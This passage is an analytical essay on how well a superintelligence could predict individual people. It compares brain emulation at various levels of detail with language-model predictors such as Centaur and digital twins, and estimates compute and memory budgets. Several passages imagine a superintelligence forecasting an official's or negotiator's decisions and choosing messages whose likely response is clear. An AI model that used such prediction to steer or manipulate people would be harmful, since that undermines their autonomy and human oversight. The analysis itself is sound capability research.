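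Borst and Houweling (2018) found that strong activity in one highly sensitive neuron can improve a rat's ability to detect a stimulus (*Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*). *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* describes the behavioural effect of single neurons as weak but statistically significant. It adds that stimulating single cells in the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex, has no such effect.

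These experiments are close to a best case for the influence of one neuron, because the rats had learned to notice very faint signals and the neuron fired several spikes. Noise probably matters most in similar conditions, when a choice is finely balanced. A few stray spikes are unlikely to change the answer of a negotiator who has nearly decided to refuse an offer. But if the negotiator is truly undecided, the best possible forecast may be close to 50%, and more biological detail would not improve it.

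Small effects could still add up over time. Boffetta and colleagues analyse a regular system that receives a weak push of strength ε from a chaotic one. The chaotic part soon becomes unpredictable and then acts on the regular part like random noise. The error in the regular part grows in proportion to ε√t, so the time it takes to reach the largest acceptable error, Δ, is proportional to (Δ/ε)². If the push is ten times weaker, the forecast stays accurate for a hundred times longer. Their example is a small asteroid moving chaotically among planets, whose orbits stay predictable for a very long time because the asteroid barely pulls on them.

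A person's habits and opinions may depend on individual spikes in a similarly weak way. If so, they could stay predictable for months or years, even though the spikes are unpredictable after half a second. The comparison is a reason for optimism, but nobody has measured the strength of that dependence in a human brain, so we can't use it to estimate how long habits and opinions would stay predictable.

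### Input can make activity more repeatable

Many network models are most chaotic when they receive no input, but a person in conversation is rarely without input. In *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009) studied a network of 1,000 units whose activity was chaotic without input. They gave every unit an input that rose and fell four times a second. A weak input added a rhythm to the chaos, and an input five times stronger eliminated the chaos. When the chaos was mild, even an input weaker than the network's internal feedback was enough to eliminate it.

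That model represents firing rates, not spikes, and Rajan and colleagues expect real neurons to stay somewhat variable because they have other sources of noise. Later models show that the effect has limits. *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (Takasu and Aoyagi, 2023) found that even very strong input could not suppress chaos if it reached too small a share of the neurons. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks* (2022) reports that input shared by many neurons must be much stronger to suppress chaos, because inhibition cancels the shared part. Most neurons in a human brain receive no direct input from the senses, so suppression is probably strongest in sensory areas and may have little effect on someone deciding alone in a quiet room.

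Nolte and colleagues provide more realistic evidence from a model of rat cortex, which they fed signals that other researchers had recorded while moving a living rat's whiskers. A small group of neurons fired at nearly the same times in every run, despite the noise. The incoming fibres supplied only 7% of the connections to neurons in one layer and less than 3% in another. When the team stopped the model's neurons from passing the response on to one another, most of the reliability disappeared, so the network must have been spreading it. Two runs from the same starting state still drifted apart as fast as they did without the input, but the input kept them within a narrower range.

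Recordings from living animals also suggest that some apparent noise is due to missing information. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from neurons in mice that were touching objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch. The number of spikes varied less than it would if firing were random, and often as little as possible given that spike counts must be whole numbers. In an experiment that did not track each touch, the same spikes could have looked random. But these neurons process touch at an early stage, and neurons involved in weighing a decision may be much less regular.

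Everyday experience suggests that behaviour can be repeatable even when spikes are not. People give the same answer every time someone asks their name, although their neurons never start in the same state twice. Much of what a person does must therefore depend on features of the brain that persist despite the noise, such as the strengths of large numbers of synapses.

### Errors smaller than the noise

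The roadmap therefore offers a softer standard for emulation, which requires only that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Two emulations of one person could diverge and still meet this standard. Since meaningful brain states develop despite the noise, Sandberg and Bostrom see no need for a model to be more exact than the brain. In the rat model, for example, synaptic noise would probably hide random voltage errors of less than about 1 millivolt.

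However, an error can be smaller than the noise and still bias a prediction. Suppose noise moves each neuron's voltage randomly by about 3 millivolts, and the model always sets it 0.3 millivolts too high. Averaged over 10,000 independent neurons, the random part shrinks to

3 / √10,000 = 0.03 millivolts,

but the constant error stays at 0.3. If a decision depends on the average, the model could meet the standard in every neuron and still give the wrong odds. A better test for predicting people would compare the model's range of behaviour with the person's, not just the size of its errors with the size of the noise.

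That test is hard to carry out because nobody can return a person to the same state and watch them decide again. A forecaster could only pool many predictions and check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The same problem makes it hard to establish a noise ceiling for a single decision.

Predicting odds also requires running the model repeatedly with different random numbers. If the true chance is p, the typical error after n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a chance of 70%, 100 runs give an error of about 5 percentage points, and 10,000 runs reduce it to about half a point. More runs would not reduce errors in the model itself.

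### Measuring a living brain

Predicting what a brain will do does not require measuring everything about it. In the rat model, the exact starting voltages stopped mattering within half a second, so a forecast of tomorrow's decision would be little worse without them. Synapse strengths, the wiring and the slower parts of the brain's chemistry last much longer, and they make one person's brain different from another's. A person's current thoughts fall in between, because ongoing activity can keep a thought in mind for seconds or longer.

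Today's methods can map wiring in detail only after death. Researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with electron microscopes and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this cost about $16,500 per neuron for the original map of the worm *C. elegans*, and about $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. For 86 billion neurons, those figures give

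86 × 10^9 × $16,500 ≈ $1.4 quadrillion

86 × 10^9 × $100 = $8.6 trillion.

Even the lower figure is probably too low at current prices, because human neurons are much larger and more intricately branched than those of a young fish. People still have to correct the software's mistakes, and this takes longer for mammalian neurons. But the cost per neuron has already fallen 165-fold, and a superintelligence could presumably do the checking itself. At one dollar per neuron, a human brain would cost $86 billion.

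A cheaper scan would still destroy the brain, so it would be no use for predicting what its owner will do next. It would also miss much of what a detailed model needs. Electron microscopes show little about a synapse's receptors or a neuron's ion channels, which help determine how strongly the synapse acts and how easily the neuron fires. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope can show its synapses, can preserve labels for these molecules, but it also works on dead tissue.

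Measurements from living brains are far less complete. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrodes can now record several thousand neurons at once, and imaging with fluorescent indicators has recorded about a million in the mouse cortex. A human brain has about 86,000 times as many. No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Non-surgical methods such as fMRI cannot distinguish individual neurons.

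Nobody can measure all the molecules in a living person's brain either. A level 6 model needs starting values for about 10^17 or 10^18 chemical concentrations, and almost all of them would have to be typical values or guesses. The extra detail would describe people in general rather than the person whose decision the model is meant to predict. The detail might still help if the person had taken a drug, since many drug effects are similar across people.

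### Many models fit the same recordings

Even good recordings may fit more than one model. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, and in every recording they fire together and raise C's voltage by 10 millivolts. Each synapse might contribute 5 millivolts, or A's might contribute 9 and B's 1. Both versions fit the recordings perfectly, and recording for longer won't help distinguish them unless A and B sometimes fire separately.

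In a brain, the same ambiguity involves trillions of synapses and the properties of each neuron. Wiring diagrams reduce it by ruling out connections that do not exist, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring how a circuit works from its structure alone is still an unsolved problem. Datasets that include both wiring and activity from the same individual are extremely rare. The most direct solution is to stimulate neurons one at a time and record the response, which researchers can do in worms but not across a living human brain.

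Some of the ambiguity would be harmless. If a thousand versions of a model all predict that an official will refuse to sign, it doesn't matter which one is right. A superintelligence could run many versions that fit the data and treat their disagreement as part of its uncertainty. This would work only if the versions covered the real possibilities. If they all lacked a relevant mechanism, the forecast would be too confident. A more detailed level adds parameters that the data may not determine, so it may not be worth the extra computation.

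### Predicting the surroundings

Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition of emulation compares a brain and a model that receive the same inputs, but a forecaster does not know a person's future inputs. Whether the official signs tomorrow may depend on a phone call this evening, a news story or a bad night's sleep. The phone call depends on another person, whose brain is just as noisy. Even a perfect emulation of the official would predict poorly if its inputs differed from the official's.

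This problem is smallest for immediate responses. If a superintelligence wants to predict how someone will answer its message, it already knows the most important input and needs to predict only a short period. It could even choose a message whose likely response is clear. To predict a decision the person will make next month, it would have to estimate the odds of many possible events and run the model under a sample of them.

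The superintelligence's own actions are also part of those surroundings. If it acted on its forecast, it might change what the person sees and hears, so it would have to predict the effects of its own actions too. Boffetta and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that the forecaster only observes the system from outside.

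## How well can people be predicted without modelling neurons?

Without modelling neurons, language models can predict a person's answers to one large survey about nine-tenths as reliably as the person repeats them two weeks later. But much of that accuracy comes from general patterns in how people answer. Models of this kind are much worse at predicting how one individual will respond to something new, which is often what a superintelligence would want to predict.

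### Choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. They further trained Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion parameters, on written transcripts of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The extra training took five days on one GPU.

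For the main test, they kept 10% of the participants out of the training data. Centaur read the instructions and everything a held-out person had done so far in the session, then gave a probability for each possible next choice. The score is the average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/T) Σ ln p_t

T is the number of choices, and p_t is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice at step t. Lower scores are better, and e^(−NLL) converts a score into a typical probability. Centaur scored 0.44, so it typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64%. The table converts the other scores the same way.

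| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 19% | 15% | |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison was slightly unfair to those models. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant separately, but here each model used one set of parameters for all participants.

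Namazova and colleagues also argue that predicting the next choice is too easy a test. Suppose a person is choosing between two slot machines, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that always expects the person to repeat their last choice will be right almost every time, but it will miss when they switch. When the team had Centaur play a similar game based on its own earlier choices, it never switched machines in some runs. Centaur also predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model on a card-sorting test outside its training data.

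The evidence on longer runs is mixed. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored unfamiliar options about as much as people do in an exploration task. Namazova and colleagues found that it failed to reproduce the main human pattern in the same task. Longer runs matter for predicting a negotiation, for example, where a forecaster may have to predict several moves before seeing any of them.

Centaur may also rely more on patterns in the sequence of choices than on understanding the situation. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took four tasks in which Centaur predicts people's choices especially well and replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. A model that followed the order would have predicted people badly, but Centaur still predicted their choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. Its predictions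 were better with the real instructions, so the instructions do have some effect. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

These criticisms damage Centaur more as a theory of the mind than as a forecasting tool, because a forecaster can use any pattern that works. But a pattern in how people repeat themselves doesn't help predict what they will do when the situation changes.

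### A thousand people and their interviews

Centaur is given only an individual's earlier choices in one experiment. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used much more information about each person. An AI interviewer interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. A language model then used each person's transcript to predict that person's answers to survey questions.

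People do not always give the same answer twice, so the team asked everyone the same questions again two weeks later. This gives a normalised score:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the model predicts ÷ share of answers the person repeats

The original 2024 version of the study reported a normalised accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, compared with about 70% for a model given only people's demographics. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the study the strongest evidence so far that a model can match a particular person, but stresses that it covers only questionnaires and simple tasks. Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model.

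| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

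Giving everyone the most common answer already gets a normalised score of 75%. Using the interview and survey answers raised the score to 92%, which closed about two-thirds of the gap between that simple guess and people's own consistency.

People's own consistency is also not a true noise ceiling, because a model can predict their answers more accurately than they repeat them. If someone has an independent 80% chance of answering yes each time they are asked a question, they will give the same answer on two occasions with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. A model given everyone's odds could therefore score above 100% relative to consistency, so there is more room for improvement than the table shows. Consistency could also be misleadingly high if people remember their first answers.

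Interviews did not help to predict behaviour with money at stake. The participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by an average of 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, while people's choices differed from their own earlier ones by 0.21. Differences between individuals were therefore partly predictable, but the model couldn't predict them from what people said about themselves.

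### Digital twins on new questions

A digital twin is a model of one real person, usually a language model given a long record of that person's answers. The best-known public dataset is Twin-2K-500, which covers about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins built from it predicted held-out answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

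In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes ranging from views on hiring algorithms to willingness to share an article. Each prediction was scored by how close it was to the real answer, so predicting 6 when the real answer was 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

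| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the demographics did not significantly change the twins' accuracy, but it did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins rank people relative to one another. A correlation of 0.20 still accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins also varied less than the real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Newer language models did not solve the problem, and twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

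Other recent results are similar. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models with a simple lookup of how each demographic group answers. None of the models beat the lookup on the General Social Survey, and on the World Values Survey they were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer personality from people's writing. Most predictions stayed close to the population average, which keeps the typical error low but captures nothing about the individual.

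Park and colleagues found better evidence of individual prediction. Given interviews and survey answers, their simulations agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a simulation that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time. Their results probably differ from those of Peng and colleagues partly because the questions were closer to the material given to the model. The interviews covered people's work, families and opinions, which are also topics in the General Social Survey, while Peng and colleagues tested their twins in new studies on unfamiliar topics.

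Many of these models also make people look too rational. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers tended to reflect facts that their human counterparts didn't know. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that fuller profiles improved predictions of how people rated advertising, but the twins' answers were still more deliberative than those of the people they copied.

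The training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant may be part of the reason language models mispredict people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on experiments with more than 200,000 participants. Assistants predicted human choices worse than the raw models they came from, and the gap was wider in newer generations. Adding facts about each participant, such as age, education and questionnaire scores, made almost no difference. The raw models kept improving, so a superintelligence could avoid some of this problem by training a model purely to predict people.

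### The cost of a prediction

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so

FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 2 × 70 × 10^9 × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to read 1,000 tokens. At the roadmap's printed rate for level 4, ten seconds of emulation needs 10^19 FLOP, about 70,000 times as much.

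The gap is smaller if the emulation updates synapses only when spikes arrive and the language model first has to process a long record of the person.

| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Reading 1,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| Reading a two-hour interview, about 9,000 tokens | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Reading 500 questionnaire answers, about 32,000 tokens | 4.5 × 10^15 |
| Ten seconds of level 4, event-driven | 2 × 10^16 |
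| Ten seconds of level 4, roadmap's printed rate | 10^19 |

In the closest comparison, the emulation needs only about four times as much computing as the language model. However, the language model can process the record once and reuse the saved intermediate results for later questions. A new question of 100 tokens would then need little more than 10^13 FLOP. The model also gives a probability for every answer at once, whereas an emulation would have to run many times to estimate these probabilities. But a language model needs more computing if it is larger or writes out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

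On real machines, the difference is much greater. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur to generate about 120,000 choices in roughly 24 hours on one GPU, or about 0.7 seconds per choice. Fudan University's Digital Brain, which runs on 14,012 GPUs, would need about 2,500 GPU-hours to simulate ten seconds of brain activity. That is more than ten million times the GPU time Centaur took per choice, although the Digital Brain's GPUs were older and slower.

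These figures leave out the computing needed to train the language model, which is far more than any one prediction needs. But the developer trains the model once and can then use it for everyone, whereas an emulation needs new measurements and fitting for each brain.

### What a diary leaves out

The main objection to predicting people this way is Zanichelli and colleagues' diary argument, that a model has to invent any memory missing from its record of the person. The 500 answers behind each digital twin come to about 128,000 characters, or a million bits. If each of 10^14 synapses stored just one bit, the brain would hold a hundred million times as much, so a vast number of different brains could have given the same 500 answers.

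Many different brains could be consistent with what is known about a person, but this is harmless when they would all respond in the same way to the question at hand. Most people would accept a large pay rise for the same job, so a model can predict that without private information. The missing information should matter most when a decision depends on a memory the person has never shared, or when a new situation brings out differences that earlier ones did not. For example, an official might refuse to sign an order because it resembles one they secretly regret signing years ago.

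There is little direct evidence about private memories, since the tests above mostly cover opinions, personality and choices. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For the other half, the model presumably relied on what similar people say. Researchers could test the argument more directly by asking people about events they had left out of their interviews, then counting how often the model made something up.

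Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes a test called HugAgent, in which language models read interviews with 54 people about subjects such as healthcare, public surveillance and housing. The best model identified people's current beliefs with 77.6% accuracy, but their answers in new hypothetical situations with only 68.6%. The participants' own answers were 85.7% consistent after two weeks. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49.4% of the time about whether someone's view would change, but when it judged that a view would change, it was good at predicting which way.

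These failures may have occurred because the models used the interviews badly, rather than because the interviews contained too little information. An interview raised GPT-4o's accuracy in new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%, but longer interviews made a smaller model slightly worse. A superintelligence could make better use of the same interviews and might also have years of someone's messages, purchases and movements, but it could not recover a memory that had left no trace in any of these records.

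Centaur's success on new tasks shows that a model can predict how people typically behave in an unfamiliar experiment. Predicting how one person will differ from the rest is harder, so this success does not resolve the objection either.

No human emulation exists yet, so nobody can say whether one would predict people better than these models. It should do better on private memories, but only if its builders had measured the synapses that store them. If they used typical values instead, the emulation would have to invent the missing memories too.

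## How many brains could a given amount of computing emulate?

At the roadmap's rates, the largest AI data centre can do enough arithmetic to run about 1,000 brains in real time at level 4, but its chips have enough memory for only about ten. At level 5 it could run one brain at a tenth of real-time speed. Even a computer with the mass of a large planet could not run one brain in real time at level 10.

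### Four computing budgets

The smallest budget considered here is an exascale supercomputer with 10^18 FLOP/s, a little over half of what El Capitan reaches.

The second is Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre by computing capacity. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 14 times the capacity of a Huawei site equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That makes Colossus 2 equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so the site peaks at about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

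The third budget is all the AI chips in the world. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, and has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022 according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At those rates, the total would reach 40 to 50 million by the end of 2026. Fifty million, or 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, seems the better guess because the January count was a minimum. Some of these chips are not running yet, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery.

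The last budget is for a hypothetical computer with the mass of a large planet. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom cites a rough estimate of 10^42 operations per second for such a computer. The estimate comes from a 1999 manuscript by Robert Bradbury and assumes only designs that engineers already understand in principle.

### Brains per budget

Dividing each computing budget by the rates printed in the roadmap gives the number of brains that budget could run in real time. A result below one is the fraction of real-time speed at which a single brain would run, so 0.1 means that one simulated second takes ten seconds.

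| Budget | FLOP/s | Level 4 (10^18 each) | Level 5 (10^22 each) | Level 6 (10^25 each) | Level 10 (10^43 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exascale supercomputer | 10^18 | 1 | 0.0001 | 10^-7 | 10^-25 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1,100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10^-22 |
| All AI chips, end of 2026 | 5 × 10^22 | 50,000 | 5 | 0.005 | 5 × 10^-21 |
| Planet-mass computer | 10^42 | 10^24 | 10^20 | 10^17 | 0.1 |

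The number of brains a computer could emulate depends more on the level of detail than on the machine, at least among existing machines. All the world's AI chips together have 50,000 times the capacity of one exascale supercomputer, but moving from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the computing needed by ten million. A superintelligence with 10^22 FLOP/s, a fifth of the capacity of all AI chips, could run 10,000 people at level 4 or one person at level 5. At level 6 it could run one person at a thousandth of real-time speed.

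With every AI chip in the world, simulating one second of a brain at level 10 would take about six trillion years. The planet-mass computer could run 10^24 brains at level 4, more than 100 trillion for each person now alive, but it has only a tenth of the arithmetic capacity needed for one brain at level 10. Signal delays between processors would slow it further. If neighbouring processors were one centimetre apart, light would take 33 picoseconds to cross the gap, so the 10^15 steps in a simulated second would take at least nine hours.

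Correcting the roadmap's arithmetic changes the middle rows of the table. Level 5 then needs 10^21 FLOP/s, so Colossus 2 could emulate one brain in real time and all AI chips combined could emulate 50. Level 6 needs perhaps 10^23 FLOP/s, so all AI chips combined could emulate one brain at half speed. Level 4 needs 10^19 FLOP/s if the program updates idle synapses, which would let Colossus 2 emulate about 100 brains, or about 10^16 FLOP/s if it skips them, which would let Colossus 2 emulate about 100,000.

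These counts also assume that every chip runs at its peak speed, but the largest brain simulations have sustained only about 1% of peak. AI chips may do worse, because most of their speed comes from units that multiply large blocks of numbers, which suits language models but not the scattered spikes of a brain simulation. Without those units, an H100 does about 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a fifteenth of its peak. At 1% of peak, Colossus 2 could emulate about ten brains at the roadmap's printed rate for level 4.

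### Memory sets a lower limit at level 4

A level 4 brain takes up 8,000 terabytes of memory in the roadmap's estimate, and the program needs access to all of it even when most synapses are idle. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Newer chips' memory has grown roughly in proportion to their speed, so Colossus 2 should have around 90,000 terabytes, and all AI chips together around 4 million terabytes.

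| Budget | People at level 4, by memory | By arithmetic, printed rate | By arithmetic, event-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 11 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| All AI chips, end of 2026 | 500 | 50,000 | 5 million |

The estimates based on CerebroSim's memory use, 2,700 to 27,000 terabytes per person, suggest these figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Even so, a computer running an event-driven program would run out of memory long before it ran out of arithmetic capacity. At level 5, arithmetic capacity would run out first, because a brain needs only a quarter more memory but at least a hundred times as much arithmetic.

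The memory limit applies to the number of different people, not the number of runs. Estimating how likely a person is to make a particular decision takes many runs of the same brain. If the synapses don't change during a short run, the runs can share one stored copy of them, and only the neurons' voltages and other fast-changing quantities need separate storage. A hundred runs of one person might then need little more memory than one run, while a hundred people would need a hundred times as much.

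Memory also makes emulating everyone alive at once a distant prospect. Emulating eight billion people at level 4 with event-driven updating would take about 8 × 10^25 FLOP/s, 1,600 times the combined computing power of all existing AI chips. At Emberson's growth rate, total computing power would reach that level in a little over six years. But the emulations would also need 16 million times as much fast memory as existing AI chips have. A superintelligence would have to compress the models heavily, or keep most of them in slower storage and load each one only when it had a question about that person.

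### Simulating all of human history

Bostrom estimated what it would take to simulate every human mind that has ever lived. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, and gave the result as 10^33 to 10^36 operations. His own factors come to slightly more:

10^11 × 50 × 3 × 10^7 × (10^14 to 10^17) = 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations.

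The error doesn't affect his argument. He wrote that a planet-mass computer could run the simulation using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second, and the corrected upper figure is 15 millionths. All of today's AI chips together would need between 10,000 and 10 million years.

Bostrom's rates per brain are below the roadmap's printed figure for level 4, and the result depends heavily on the rate chosen. On the planet-mass computer, simulating all of human history would take 0.15 milliseconds at level 4, 1.5 seconds at level 5 and 25 minutes at level 6. At level 10 it would take about 5 × 10^13 years, more than 3,000 times the age of the universe. Bostrom's conclusion that a mature civilisation could run vast numbers of such simulations therefore holds if emulating a brain requires modelling ion channels (level 5) or cell chemistry (level 6), but not if it requires modelling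 individual molecules (level 10).

Bostrom leaves out the computing needed for the simulated world because he expects it to be small. People take in at most about 10^8 bits per second through their senses, and the program could fill in microscopic details only when someone looked. He also considers simulating one person or a small group in full and everyone else only well enough to seem real. Similarly, a superintelligence predicting a negotiation might use a detailed model of the negotiator and rough models of the colleagues who will phone the negotiator. Bostrom doubts that the rough models would necessarily take much less computing, since a convincing imitation of a person may need much of what a person has.

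A planet-mass computer seems to have enough material to reach 10^42 instructions per second. Bostrom mentions a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 instructions per second. Reaching 10^42 would take 10^21 of these cubes, which would occupy about a millionth of the Earth's volume, not counting power supply and cooling.

Energy is the harder requirement. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would need at least 3 × 10^21 watts under Landauer's principle, about 17,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A solid sphere the size of Jupiter could get rid of the heat only if its surface were at about 1,100°C. Bostrom specifies the computer's mass but not its shape, so its builders could spread it in thin sheets around a star. They could also use reversible operations, which don't have to erase bits.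 Either would be a much larger engineering project than filling a planet with processors.

### The roadmap's forecast dates

Sandberg and Bostrom forecast when a million dollars would buy enough processing power for each level. They made one forecast from the prices of ordinary computers, which had been falling tenfold every 6.4 years, and another from supercomputers, where the drop took 3.7 years. The faster forecast contains a mistake. Their formula for supercomputers is

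MFLOP/s per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((year − 2008)/3.7),

where one MFLOP/s is a million FLOP/s. For 2019 this gives about 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, so a million dollars would buy 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of what level 4 needs. The printed dates fit a machine costing $100 million, which is roughly what Roadrunner, the supercomputer they used to set the formula, cost in 2008. The last column below applies the formula to a budget of one million dollars.

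| Level | Ordinary computers, as printed | Supercomputers, as printed | Supercomputers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| 10 | 2201 | 2111 | 2119 |

The corrected date for level 4 has arrived, so we can check it. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Suppose a chip as fast as 2.5 H100s, Cottier and Bye's rating for Nvidia's B200 and B300, costs $40,000. A million dollars then buys 25 chips with a combined peak of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, before paying for servers, networking and a building. For the same money in 2026, the supercomputer formula predicts 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s and the formula for ordinary computers predicts 2.3 × 10^15. The 25 chips therefore provide about 12 times less computing than the first forecast and 27 times more than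 the second.

At that price, the 10^18 FLOP/s for level 4 takes 400 chips and costs $16 million, while the 10^22 for level 5 takes four million chips and costs $160 billion. If a brain model can't use the chips' matrix units, a million dollars buys only a few times 10^15 FLOP/s, close to the slower forecast. An event-driven model might need no more than that, so the million-dollar machine for level 4 may already exist, considering arithmetic alone.

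The memory forecast has turned out worse. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that by 2019 a million dollars would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for level 4. Getting that much fast memory would take about 40,000 AI chips, or $1.6 billion. Ordinary memory costs far less per terabyte, but processors take longer to read it. According to the roadmap, the amount of memory a dollar buys had been growing tenfold every 4.8 years, while access time took 18.9 years to improve as much. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that emulations might therefore need many small processors, each with its own memory.

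An emulation needs scanning and neuroscience as well as computing hardware. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios for when each would be ready. In scenarios where an emulation is ever built, the median date for the first was 2064. Hardware was ready last in 56% of scenarios, and in those the first emulation uses the whole budget. If neuroscience is ready last, hardware has had extra years to get cheaper, and the number of emulated brains could jump from zero to thousands or far more as soon as someone works out how to build one.

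The largest of these jumps depend on doubtful forecasts of computing prices. In Sandberg's median scenario, one dollar buys hardware that runs 7.7 × 10^26 instructions per second in 2100. If each instruction erased one bit, that hardware would draw at least 2.2 megawatts, which would cost about $220 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Sandberg notes that the model ignores energy costs and warns that its inputs are largely his own guesses.

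### Running slower than real time

A superintelligence could use a finer level on the same hardware if it ran the simulation more slowly. With 10^22 FLOP/s, simulating ten seconds of a person's thought at level 6 would take just under three hours. That is fast enough to predict how someone will answer an offer tomorrow, but too slow for a live conversation. Simulating a full day would take 2.7 years.

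However slowly it runs, a level 6 brain takes up a million terabytes, about a quarter of the fast memory on all AI chips.

Short predictions also let the same computer simulate more people. If it could run 1,000 brains at once, it could make 8.6 million ten-second predictions a day. In practice, it would have to load each new person's synapses from storage, and moving thousands of terabytes could easily take longer than the simulation.

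### Special-purpose chips

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that custom hardware could cut the price of computing by one or two orders of magnitude compared with supercomputers, and by several if emulations could run on cheap specialised chips such as the graphics processors in home computers. AI chips have since become much faster at multiplying large blocks of numbers, but the low efficiency of existing brain simulations suggests that spiking networks benefit little from this.

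A superintelligence could design chips for processing spikes, with memory next to every processor, or change the model to suit the chips it already has. Changing the model would work best with surrogate neurons made of small artificial networks, whose calculations are closer to what AI chips do well. A human cortex made of leaky memory neurons would need the 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s estimated earlier, so Colossus 2's peak would be enough for about 1,800 cortices. This model would need more arithmetic than event-driven point neurons, because each neuron updates all its inputs at every step, but it would use the chips more efficiently. Memory would still limit how many different people could be emulated.

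### Energy and the physical minimum

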